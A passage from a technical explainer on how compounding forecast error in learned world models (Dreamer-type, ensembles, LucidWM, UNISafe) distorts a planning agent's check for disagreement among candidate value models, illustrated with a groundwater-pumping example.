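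Forecast error grows because the model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. One way to avoid this is to predict the end of the plan in a single jump. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds a trade-off, since the jump becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows. A single jump also gives only the final state, while a value model that scores every month needs the months in between.

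### What drives the error in practice

The bound assumes that every one-step error is as large as possible and that all the errors push in the same direction. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in practice. Their controlled tests used a simulated linear system in which disturbances die away if a single number, the system's eigenvalue, is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They trained neural networks to predict the system one step ahead and then ran long forecasts.

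The system's stability affected forecast error more than anything else the researchers varied. In clearly stable systems the error soon levelled off. As the eigenvalue approached 1 the forecasts quickly got worse, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. Extra random noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables made little difference when the researchers kept the strength of the dynamics the same. The type of model did matter on simulated robot tasks, but the best type often differed between tasks. A better network may therefore do little to extend the forecast horizon if the system itself is unstable.

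In most cases, Lambert and colleagues note, forecast error levelled off when the forecasts were already useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicted zero had about the same long-range error as the neural networks. Its error is limited, but it predicts the same outcome for every plan, so a plan check that used it would measure the same disagreement for all of them. Dreamer-type world models, whose forecasts can drift back to familiar states, have a milder form of this problem.

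The bound's horizon is counted in steps, not time. The researchers used flight data from a small quadrotor recorded at two control frequencies, and forecasts were clearly more accurate at the lower frequency, even though the same number of steps covered more time. A world model with longer steps may therefore forecast further into the future, but it risks skipping over a brief bad state. The researchers also report that most planners that replan look 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little checking of forecast accuracy at that range.

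Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study worlds that consist of connected parts, such as software tools that call one another. Some of their world models predict both the condition of each part and the connections between parts, and errors in one then feed errors in the other. Let $L_X$ and $M_A$ be the factors by which each kind of error would grow on its own, and let $L_A$ and $M_X$ be the rates at which each passes into the other. The combined growth factor is

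$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(L_X + M_A) + \sqrt{(L_X - M_A)^2 + 4 L_A M_X}\Big]$$

Suppose each of two kinds of error would shrink by a tenth per step on its own, so that both factors are 0.9, but each also adds a fifth of its size to the other at every step. Then $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.8 + 0.4) = 1.1$. A designer who tested the two halves of the model separately would expect the results in the top row of the table above but get those in the bottom row.

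Discounting does not always offset the growth in forecast error. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a growth factor of 1.1, the product is 1.045, so later errors still weigh more than earlier ones. Song and Cai show that whenever this product exceeds 1, their bound on the reward lost by planning with the wrong model grows faster than linearly with the horizon.

Their experimental results are more mixed than the theory. They trained six kinds of world model on seven artificial networks with 50 parts each and ran forecasts of up to 48 steps. On every network, planning losses were substantially larger at 32 steps than at one step. But for five of the six models, the median prediction error fell over the first eight steps, then rose by 10 to 62% by step 48, staying well below its one-step level. The sixth model was poor from the start, and on one network its error reached the billions while two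 other models stayed accurate.

For the chain-shaped network, the researchers estimated a growth factor of 8.7, so the bound would allow an error to grow by a factor of about $10^{30}$ in 32 steps, but the measured error shrank slightly. An agent's designer should therefore measure forecast error at the horizon the planner will use, and treat the formula as a description of what can go wrong.

Even with a good measurement, the plans that most need a disagreement check are likely to be those with the least reliable forecasts. Lambert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy mirrors the distribution of its training data, and *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that the condition on $L$ has to hold for the states a forecast passes through, not only for states in the data. Value models also agree mostly where there is data. For example, a town that has never pumped heavily has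 no evidence of how its aquifer behaves when the water table is very low, or of how much people would mind.

### The usable horizon

A forecast error affects the check only if it changes the gap between the value models' scores. If the gap between two models' scores changes by at most $c$ points per metre of depth, then the gap on the forecast state differs from the gap on the true state by at most $c\, e_h$.

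With $c = 1$, $L = 1.1$ and an alarm that goes off when the measured gap reaches 0.5, the usable horizon is 18 months. The forecast error is at most 0.46 metres after 18 months and 0.51 metres after 19. Through month 18, a plan with no real disagreement therefore cannot set off the alarm, and a measured gap of zero rules out a true gap of 0.5. From month 19, neither is guaranteed.

Readings close to the threshold are ambiguous well before that. At 10 months, the manager can't tell from a reading between 0.34 and 0.66 whether the true gap is above 0.5. At 18 months, the ambiguous range is 0.04 to 0.96, which covers almost every reading the manager is likely to see. By 20 months, a plan with a true gap of 1 can have a measured gap of 0.43 and pass without an alarm, while an undisputed plan can have a measured gap of 0.57 and trigger a false alarm.

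For a threshold $\tau$ and $L$ above 1, the error reaches the threshold at

$$h^* = \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + \tau (L - 1)/(c\,\epsilon)\big)}{\ln L}$$

which is 18.8 here. Because of the logarithm, better one-step accuracy brings disappointing gains. Halving $\epsilon$ extends the usable horizon from 18 months to 25, and a model ten times as accurate reaches only 41. Lowering $L$ from 1.1 to 1.05 does as much as halving $\epsilon$. At $L = 1$ the limit is about 50 months, and at $L = 0.9$ there is none, because the error never gets past 0.1.

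The constant $c$ describes the difference between the value models, not the steepness of either one. If both models deduct 100 points per metre, the gap between them stays constant and forecast errors cancel out of the comparison. But if the aquifer model deducted 15 points the moment the water table crossed its limit, an error of a centimetre near the limit could create or hide the entire disagreement. With $c = 5$, the usable horizon in the example falls to 7 months.

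These figures are for the gap in a single future month. The plan check adds up scores over all the months, so the errors add up too. At $L = 1.1$, the possible error in the total gap passes 0.5 after 8 months. A designer would normally raise the threshold for a longer plan. If the threshold allows 0.5 for every month in the plan, the limit becomes 29 months. Song and Cai work out the case of $L = 1$ without discounting, where the possible error in a total grows with the square of the horizon. For the water table, that error is about 12 points over 50 months.

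*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several partial remedies for compounding error, including shorter horizons, ensembles, and returning regularly to observed evidence. An agent that replans after every action already returns to observed evidence regularly. A disagreement 30 months ahead comes within an 18-month usable horizon after 12 months of pumping. Waiting until then is good enough if the manager can still change course.

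### Scoring every value model on every forecast

An agent with an ensemble of world models gets several forecasts for each plan, so the spread of its scores can mix value disagreement with forecast uncertainty. To separate the two, the agent can score each world model's forecast with each value model and put the totals in a grid. Taking careless shortcuts with the grid can hide disagreement or make it appear where there is none.

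Suppose the manager is considering a new canal. World model A predicts that the water will end up on the farms, and world model B predicts that it will end up in a wetland. One value model gives a point if the farms get the water, and the other if the wetland does.

| Value model | Forecast of world model A | Forecast of world model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wetland model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

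If the agent averages each value model's totals over the forecasts before comparing them, both averages are 0.5 and it finds no disagreement. But the two value models will disagree by a full point whichever world model is right, so the variance of their scores within each forecast is 0.25.

The agent should average over the random forecasts of each world model, as advised earlier, but not across world models. Each forecast from a single random world model could really happen. If a coin toss decided where the water went, both value models would rate the gamble at 0.5 and agree about whether to take it. But when two world models contradict each other, at most one of them is right, so their forecasts do not describe a gamble.

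The opposite mistake is to give each value model its own forecast. Suppose two identical value models would both give one forecast a total of 10 and another a total of 0. If the agent scores the first forecast with one model and the second with the other, the totals are 10 and 0, with a standard deviation of 5. In the full grid, each forecast gets the same total from both models, so the measured disagreement is 0.

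Pairing of this kind is common in work on exploration. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) draw several pairs of a transition model and a reward function, and compute the long-term value of the agent's behaviour under each pair. Their agent explores where more data would help, whether the uncertainty is about transitions or reward. An agent deciding whether to consult people needs to keep the two separate. For example, the townspeople can say whether they would rather have the water on the farms or in the wetland, but most cannot predict where it will go.

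The full grid separates the two exactly. Write $G_{km}$ for the total that value model $k$ gives to the forecast of world model $m$. The variance of all the totals in the grid splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{mean}_m \big[\operatorname{var}_k\, G_{km}\big] + \operatorname{var}_m \big[\operatorname{mean}_k\, G_{km}\big]$$

The term with the mean on the outside is value disagreement, and the other is forecast uncertainty. For the canal, value disagreement is 0.25 and forecast uncertainty is 0. For the identical value models, they are 0 and 25.

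Most plans involve both value disagreement and forecast uncertainty. Suppose the manager adds another world model to the three-year example, one in which rain refills the aquifer faster. Under the original forecast, the supply model and the aquifer model give "pump more" totals of 60 and 20. Under the new one, they give 60 and 40. The variances within the two forecasts are 400 and 100, so value disagreement is their average, 250. The mean totals are 40 and 50, so forecast uncertainty is 25. Value disagreement therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total variance. Averaging obscures how much the disagreement depends on the forecast, since the standard deviation is 20 points if the original world model is right and only 10 if the new one is. A cautious agent could use the larger figure.

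The grid is practical when scoring takes little compute compared with forecasting. Using five world models would increase the 2,560 forecasts of Bista's planner to 12,800, and scoring each with five value models would produce 64,000 totals. An agent can avoid most of this computation by searching with one or two world models and filling in the full grid only for the best few plans.

No grid can correct an error that all the world models share. If they all leave out ground compaction, every forecast is too mild, and the value models may agree about all of them. Forecasts that spread too widely cause the opposite problem, because value models may disagree about states that the plan would never reach. The method Infoprop tackles this spread by stopping forecasts early.

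### How disagreement adds up along a plan

Suppose two value models differ by 0.1 points each month, always in the same direction. After 100 months their totals differ by 10 points. If the monthly differences had the same typical size but were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would largely cancel, and the totals would typically differ by $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ point. The gap between the totals therefore grows in proportion to the horizon when the monthly difference is constant, but with the square root of the horizon when the differences are independent.

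When errors in the scores are independent, a longer horizon makes a lasting difference easier to detect, because the difference adds up faster than the error. If the lasting difference is 0.1 points a month and each month's measured gap has an independent error of 0.3 points, the error is larger at first. The two totals are equal after 9 months, and after 100 months the difference is 10 points and the error is about 3.

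An error in one month's forecast depth usually carries over to the next. With $L = 1$, $c = 1$ and a new random error of 0.01 metres each month, the typical error in the total gap grows with the horizon to the power 1.5. This error is about 2 points after 50 months, when the lasting difference amounts to 5 points, and the two are equal at about 300 months. So even when the errors are random, a longer forecast eventually makes a lasting disagreement harder to see.

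Many methods for tracking uncertainty over a plan rely on independence. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, introduced the best known of them. The ordinary Bellman equation computes the value of a state from its immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. Their equation does the same for the variance of that value, which measures how unsure the agent is. They derived an upper limit on the variance, and Luis and colleagues later found a version that gives the variance exactly. For a fixed policy and uncertain rewards it is

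$$U(s) = \operatorname{Var}\big[r(s)\big] + \gamma^2\, u(s) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \bar p}\big[U(s')\big]$$

Here $r(s)$ is the average reward under the policy in state $s$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the transition models that the agent considers possible. The middle term covers uncertainty about where the next step leads:

$$u(s) = \operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim \bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim p}\big[V^{p}(s')\big]\Big]$$

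where $V^p$ is the value under transition model $p$ and $\bar V$ is its average over the models. The agent takes the whole spread of next-state values and subtracts the part that comes from real randomness, which more data would not remove. In a small example, the tightest earlier limit gave a variance of 21.3 where the true figure was 15.7.

The method depends on adding variances instead of standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues show why with a chain of $H$ states whose rewards are independently uncertain. Adding the standard deviations overstates the uncertainty about the total reward by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. In a test with a chain of 10 states, an agent that added standard deviations took far longer to discover that a different action was better.

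For value disagreement, the same rule errs in the opposite direction. Luis and colleagues require, among other conditions, that uncertain rewards in different states be independent. Candidate value models usually violate this condition. They tend to differ over something lasting, such as how much a low water table matters, so if the aquifer model is right about one dry year, it is also right about the next.

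In the three-year example, the yearly scores for "pump more" have standard deviations of 0, 7.5 and 12.5. Because the gap always has the same sign, these add up to the plan check's 20. The uncertainty Bellman equation, without discounting, adds their squares and takes the square root of the sum, which gives 14.6. A manager with $\lambda = 0.6$ would then score "pump more" at 31.3 and choose it over "pump as now", which scores 30, even though the correct score for "pump more" is 28. When the difference is the same at every step, the equation understates the disagreement over $H$ steps by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or tenfold over 100 steps.

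The equation can also overstate disagreement. It gives a standard deviation of 14.1 instead of zero for the two value models whose disagreements cancel out (20 and 0 against 0 and 20).

The plan check avoids both errors because it compares totals. Luis and colleagues tested a comparable direct method, which takes the spread of the long-term values across the sampled pairs. It produced larger estimates than their equation, and agents using it explored less efficiently, particularly with few samples. But in their grid-world tests, they gave the agent independent beliefs about the reward in each state, so the results aren't evidence against using the direct method for lasting differences. They also acknowledge that neural networks break the independence conditions for transitions, since training a network on one state changes its predictions for others.

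The equation remains useful for cautious agents whose uncertainty is mainly about the world. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, adapts the method so that a single setting determines whether the agent seeks or avoids uncertainty.

### Searching for the plan with the least disagreement

A check that is accurate on average for any given plan can still be badly wrong about the plan that the agent chooses. Suppose the manager compares 1,000 plans, and the true disagreement about every one of them is 1. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the lowest reading is expected to be about

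$$1 - 0.3 \times 3.24 \approx 0.03$$

A manager who picks the plan with the lowest reading gets one that seems to be undisputed and is as disputed as all the others. With 10 plans the lowest reading would be about 0.54, and with 100 about 0.25. (A real standard deviation cannot be negative, so normal errors are only an approximation this close to zero.)

Smith and Winkler (2006) call this effect the optimizer's curse. In an example from their paper, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that alternative will get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. Likewise, when the agent looks for the lowest estimate, the one it finds will on average be too low. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows this for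 minimisation in general.

The effect weakens as the alternatives' true values move further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the gap between true values equals the standard deviation of the errors, to 0.21 when the gap is twice as large, and to 0.07 when it is three times as large. The original paper gave the middle two figures as 0.22 and 0.05. The chance of choosing the best alternative rises from 33% to 98% as the gap grows.

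With many plans, even a clear difference in disagreement may not be enough to identify the undisputed plan. Suppose one plan out of the 1,000 is truly undisputed and the other 999 each have a disagreement of 1, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the errors. The undisputed plan has an average reading of 0, and the lowest reading among the other 999 is expected to be about 0.03. The manager has only about an even chance of finding the undisputed plan.

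The search also favours plans with unreliable forecasts. If 500 of the plans have errors of 0.1, the other 500 have errors of 0.3, and the true disagreement is again 1 for every plan, the expected lowest reading is about 0.70 in the reliable group and about 0.09 in the unreliable group. The manager would nearly always pick from the unreliable group, which is likely to contain the long and unfamiliar plans. Similar plans tend to share their errors, which reduces the effect. If half of the error variance is common to all 1,000 plans, the expected lowest reading is 0.31 instead of 0.03.

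Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before measuring. If true disagreements average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the measurement errors have the same standard deviation, the corrected figure lies halfway between the reading and 1. A reading of 0.03 becomes about 0.5. When all the readings are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their ranking. When some are noisier than others, it pulls those further, so it can change which plan ranks first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) stresses that the best correction depends on whether one wants to choose well or to know how good the choice is. An agent that compares the reading with an alarm threshold needs to know how good the choice is.

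A simpler safeguard is to measure the chosen plan again with world models that were not used in the search. If their errors are independent of the earlier models' errors, the new reading averages 1, as it should. The second measurement will not remove errors that both sets of world models share.

In principle, the worst-case bound does not depend on how many plans the manager compares. At $L = 1.1$ and 10 months, no plan with a true gap of 1 can show a gap below 0.84, whether the manager compares ten plans or a million. But the bound needs an $\epsilon$ that holds in every state that any of the plans would reach, and a designer can measure only the average error in familiar states. The more plans a search covers, the more likely it is to find one that leads to a state where the error is much larger.

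## Dreamer-type world models: forecasts that drift back to familiar states

The errors in the water-table forecasts could go in either direction. In one common kind of world model, errors tend to pull a forecast towards states like those in the training data. This is a problem for the plan check because the candidate value models usually agree about such states.

These world models come from Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to act from camera images. Predicting every pixel of every future image would be slow, so Dreamer uses a recurrent state-space model. It compresses what the agent has seen into an internal state, which is a list of numbers, and makes its forecasts there. The internal state consists of a memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

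$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The network $q$ receives the current image $o_t$, while $p$ predicts the random part from the memory alone. Training makes the two networks' outputs more similar. While the agent acts, it uses $q$, so each new image corrects the internal state. When it forecasts, it has no new images, so it uses $p$ and feeds each prediction back in. Another network estimates the reward from the internal state.

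In training, $p$ learns to predict the internal states produced from real images. It is not trained on what follows a situation missing from the data, and in such a situation it may predict a familiar state that could not really come next.

### Growing error with little disagreement

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop and making a two-legged walker run. They trained agents for a million steps each, with five random seeds per task, and tested two versions of the recurrent state-space model. To measure forecast uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next internal state and computed how much the predictions differed.

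For each trained agent, they collected 50-step forecasts from 1,000 random starting states. From the states in these forecasts, they picked the ten with the least ensemble disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the most as unfamiliar starts. They then made ten new 50-step forecasts from each, with the agent's policy choosing the actions.

For comparison, they used an ensemble that forecasts physical states directly on a similar cheetah task. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty rose. The recurrent state-space model's forecast instead joined the paths of familiar forecasts. The researchers call this attractor behaviour. They identified it by looking at two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and they describe this part of the study as qualitative and not definitive. The plots showed similar patterns for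 all four tasks and both versions of the model.

They also measured the error directly by training a decoder to read body positions from the internal state, replaying each forecast's actions in the simulator, and comparing the positions. The paper plots the results at each step, averaged over 500 forecasts, but gives no error values in the text. The error accumulated over the forecast from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Ensemble disagreement stayed low throughout forecasts from familiar starts, while in those from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same low level. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

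Choosing starts for their extreme readings exaggerates the fall in disagreement, because a reading that is high partly by chance will usually be lower at the next step. This effect doesn't explain the result for familiar starts. It would have raised their readings, but they stayed low while the error grew.

Forecasts without images also consistently overestimated rewards, while forecasts that received images predicted them accurately. Berger and colleagues measured this by subtracting the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator from the predicted reward, then averaging the difference over 5,000 forecasts at each step. The researchers suggest that the familiar states are also high-reward states, which makes sense because a trained agent spends most of its time performing well.

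Part of this gap may come from how they made the comparison. The policy chose each action to suit the forecast state, and the simulator then replayed those actions without adjusting them to what happened in the simulation. A running robot that cannot correct its balance will soon do badly. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports the reverse comparison for simulated driving, replaying the actions of 512 real trajectories inside the world model. The forecasts were too pessimistic, with too many severe failures such as collisions. In both studies, rewards were higher in the setting for which the actions had been chosen, whether that was the world model or the simulator. An agent that commits to a whole plan would suffer the full gap that Berger and colleagues measured, but one that replans after each action would probably suffer less.

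Optimism also varies between models. *MiraBench* (2026) tested video world models for robots with about 30 clips each, changing the prompts so that the task should fail. One model still predicted success in 60% of cases and another in 38%, while a third never did.

### How value disagreement could disappear

Berger and colleagues used one reward function per task and did not test candidate value models, so this is an inference from their results. Suppose a plan would lead to an unfamiliar state that the value models disagree about. If the forecast drifts back to a familiar state, all the value models score that state instead, and their scores agree.

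In the groundwater example, a correct forecast gives "pump more" totals of 60 from the supply model and 20 from the aquifer model. Suppose that the world model was trained only on years with a normal water table, and that its forecast returns to a normal depth before the second year. Both value models then give 20 points every year, for a total of 60 each, so the check detects no disagreement and "pump more" wins at any penalty weight. If the forecast instead shows the low water table in the second year and returns to normal in the third, the totals are 60 and 45. The spread is then 7.5 instead of 20, and preventing the heavier pumping requires a $\lambda$ above 3, compared with 0.5 for the correct forecast.

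A longer horizon would not help, because it would only add more years with a normal water table. Using several world models would not help either if all their forecasts drift back. Errors of this kind would therefore mostly hide disagreement rather than inflate it. The planner would also tend to choose the affected plans, because their forecasts end in familiar states with high rewards.

Not every large forecast error has this effect. A forecast of a running cheetah may be off by half a stride, which is a large error in body position. But the real and predicted states are both familiar, and the value models agree about both. The danger comes from plans that lead to unfamiliar states. Berger and colleagues' unfamiliar starts are therefore closer to the case that matters for value disagreement, although the evidence from their familiar starts is cleaner.

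Disagreement can disappear even before the forecast begins. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 control tasks, basing it on Dreamer 4, a later design that uses a transformer. When the model compressed and reconstructed an image of a maze it had never seen, it could place the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same internal state. Value models that read only the internal state would then have to give both the same score. In either case, the state check could fail along with the plan check.

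One system, *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026), does compare several value estimates along Dreamer-type forecasts. It trains an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate the total future reward from a state. The critics all learn from the same reward function, so their spread reflects limited data rather than uncertainty about what people want. ELVIS adds a multiple of the spread to the critics' average. Where the sum is high, it relies less on the rest of the forecast and more on the critics' average estimate. It therefore does not penalize a plan for disagreement as such.

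On 14 simulated tasks, planning 15 steps ahead worked much better than planning five, and replacing this adjustable weighting with a fixed one lowered performance considerably. The weighting depends on the average as well as the spread, so the experiment doesn't show how much the spread contributed.

### LucidWM: keeping a record of doubtful steps

If a forecast passes through an unsupported step and then returns to familiar states, checking only the later states will not reveal the problem. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with LucidWM, which records doubtful steps and keeps that record for the rest of the forecast.

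LucidWM works with world models whose internal state contains categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. An ordinary Dreamer network outputs a probability for each value. LucidWM reads the same network's outputs as amounts of evidence, adds them up to get a total $S$, and computes the doubt about the transition:

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

The constant $W$ is 2 in most of the experiments. If the network kept a table of every situation and action, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had tried a given action in a given situation. Eight tries would give a doubt of 0.2, and none would give a doubt of 1, even if the situation and the action were each familiar separately. By this measure, an ordinary DreamerV3 model has a fixed doubt of 0.01, as if the agent had experienced every possible transition 198 times.

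A neural network has no such table, so Wen and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes all evidence towards zero. Fitting the observed transitions keeps the evidence higher where the agent has experience, while it tends to fall elsewhere. The researchers can show this for a network only by experiment.

The trust in each step is 1 minus its doubt, rescaled so that a doubt of 0.01 gives full trust. To get the trust $C_n$ in a forecast after $n$ steps, LucidWM multiplies the trust in all the steps so far:

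$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1 - u_k}{1 - 0.01}$$

Here $u_k$ is the doubt at step $k$, averaged over the categorical variables. In an example from the paper, an eight-step forecast has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 at every other step. Trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and stays at 0.37 until the end, even though steps 5 to 8 look normal.

The plan score weights each predicted reward by the trust that remains when the forecast reaches it:

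$$J = r_0 + \gamma\, C_1 r_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} C_{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H C_H\, v(s_H)$$

Here $r_k$ is the predicted reward and $v(s_H)$ is the critic's estimate of all reward after the horizon. Berger and colleagues expect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem and that the world model may also have to change. LucidWM is a partial test of this because it changes both how the world model learns and how it measures uncertainty.

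### What the tests of LucidWM show

Wen and colleagues built LucidWM into four world models (DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM) and compared its measure of uncertainty with 17 others, using 11 of these in each of two tests. In one test, they opened a maze room that had been sealed during training and calculated how often a frame from that room got a higher uncertainty reading than a familiar frame, where 0.5 is chance. LucidWM scored between 0.77 and 0.96 and came first on all four world models. On DreamerV3, an ensemble of three separately trained models scored only 0.21, so it usually rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze.

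The other test is closer to checking a plan. The researchers replaced the actions in a forecast with random ones and measured how much each reading rose. LucidWM's doubt reading rose the most in all 16 combinations of world model and task, though the margin was sometimes tiny. On DreamerV3 it rose by 30% to 133%, while the disagreement of a five-member ensemble stayed within about 10% of its original level.

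A related experiment complicates the attractor finding. The researchers ran 48 forecasts of 40 steps with random actions, starting from real states in the walker task. The forecasts of both LucidWM and ordinary DreamerV3 moved far from familiar states, and LucidWM's median doubt crossed its alarm level within ten steps. Berger and colleagues instead let a trained policy choose the actions, which tends to lead to familiar states. Whether a forecast drifts back may therefore depend on the plan as well as the world model.

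The researchers also tested LucidWM as an alarm. In 20 consecutive falls by a simulated cheetah, the doubt crossed its alarm level before every fall, a median of four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions, which measures how spread out they are, never raised the alarm. All of these runs ended in a fall, so the result doesn't show how often the alarm would go off without one.

In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent reached the goal in 190 steps when it turned around after its doubt stayed high, and in 362 steps when it ignored the doubt. This comparison is a single pair of runs from one seed. The agent responded to doubt about what it was currently seeing, so its method is closer to a state check than a plan check. Across the two altered mazes, the agent turned around 145 times, 143 of them inside a changed room.

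The best test of the plan score itself used Crafter, a survival game. At each step, the agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps, scored them with a slight variant of $J$, and took the first action of the best one. Over 50 seeds of 1,000 steps each, weighting by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps and raised the median life from 236 to 253 steps. These gains are fairly small, given that the weighting changed the agent's choice at 43% of steps.

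Trust also falls simply because a forecast gets longer. When the researchers discarded the least trusted fifth of forecast steps, the average error of the rest fell, but discarding the latest steps worked about as well. Trust was more useful when they compared steps at the same depth. Discarding steps by trust then removed 11.0% of the error on average over ten runs, compared with 3.6% for entropy.

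Wen and colleagues did not repeat the 50-step test from *Biased Dreams*, and their planning forecasts were only 15 or 16 steps long. They also used one reward function per task, so they did not test whether trust helps an agent detect value disagreement.

Using $J$ for that purpose is a problem because it shrinks untrusted rewards towards zero, and the zero point of a value model is usually arbitrary. Suppose the forecast for "pump more" is correct but has a trust of 1, 0.61 and 0.37 in its three years, while "pump as now" is fully trusted. Weighting the yearly scores by trust gives "pump more" totals of 39.6 and 21.2, and the manager rejects it at any $\lambda$ above about 0.04. Subtracting 20 points from every yearly score of both value models does not change which outcomes are better, but the trust-weighted totals for "pump more" become 0 and −18.4, while "pump as now" gets −30 from both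 models. The manager now pumps more unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3. Without trust weighting, the threshold is 0.5 with or without the subtraction.

Trust weighting also cuts the measured disagreement from 20 to 9.2, although the two value models disagree as much as before. An agent with several value models could avoid both problems by leaving the scores unweighted and using trust as a separate warning. If trust is low, the agent would disregard agreement among the value models and could choose another plan or ask a person.

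### Why an ensemble can still help

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) report in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that ensemble disagreement does make Dreamer-type models safer. Their system, UNISafe, is a safety filter that replaces a robot's proposed action when it could lead to a failure. They observed the same kind of forecast error in a simple driving task, where the world model had no data on cars entering a certain forbidden region. In forecasts that entered that region, the car jumped to a safe place.

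UNISafe treats such a forecast as a failure because of the step at which it left familiar territory. An ensemble predicts the next internal state from the current state and action, and its disagreement is the uncertainty $u$. The filter gives each state a safety margin, which is negative if a classifier recognises a failure or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\ell = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

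Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The filter then looks for the actions that keep the lowest margin in the whole forecast as high as possible. Leaving discounting aside, the value of a state is

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

Because of the minimum, a single step above the threshold makes the whole forecast's value negative, however familiar the later states look. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary trajectories kept out of training, so that few of them would exceed it.

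They also showed why the uncertainty should depend on the action as well as the state. In a version of the driving task where the training data contained no failures, cars using UNISafe stayed safe in 96.7% of runs, compared with 64.0% when the researchers measured only how familiar the predicted state looked.

In a simulated task of pulling a block out of a stack, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. The added caution raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%. The researchers also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, using each filter. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty and 8% with UNISafe. In the driving task, UNISafe's advantage disappeared once the training data included enough random trajectories, as one would expect if it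 mainly compensates for missing data.

These results are mostly compatible with those of Berger and colleagues, who also found high disagreement at the beginning of forecasts from unfamiliar starts. UNISafe acts on that early signal and does not need disagreement to stay high afterwards. Acting on an early signal would not help with forecasts from familiar starts, where the error grows gradually and no single step stands out. An equivalent value check would record the least supported step in each forecast and treat any agreement among the value models after it as unreliable.

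The results of Wen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with UNISafe, because the ensemble they tested on DreamerV3 hardly responded to random actions. They did not test UNISafe's measure, which separates lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, so the difference may lie in how each group computed disagreement. The type of world model may also matter. Hansen and Wang found that variation between repeated predictions of their Dreamer 4-type model tracked its real forecast error on 9,000 sequences of 24 frames, as did two other measures. Those sequences came from tasks in the training set, so they were an easier test than an entirely new situation.

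UNISafe can fail when the world changes after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the driving task in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low there, and the car hit an obstacle. Seo and colleagues had assumed no unknown disturbances, so this failure is outside the conditions they set. But it shows that an ensemble can agree on a wrong forecast when the situation looks familiar.

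Cao and Bansal propose comparing each predicted internal state with the one inferred from the next image. Their filter widens the range of possible next states as recent errors grow, and rates each action by the worst state in that range. In the slippery zone, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the collision. The method works only once the agent has begun to act, so it cannot replace a check made before the first action. If the agent replans as it acts, the errors could warn it to stop relying on its forecasts, provided that they appear while it can still change course.

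## Infoprop: forecasts that spread too widely and when to stop them

Forecasts that drift back to familiar states mostly hide value disagreement, but forecasts can also spread too widely. This can happen when an agent forecasts in the usual way with an ensemble of world models that predict physical quantities directly, such as positions and speeds. The forecasts then cover more outcomes than the plan could produce, and the value models may disagree about outcomes that would not occur.

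### A random member at each step

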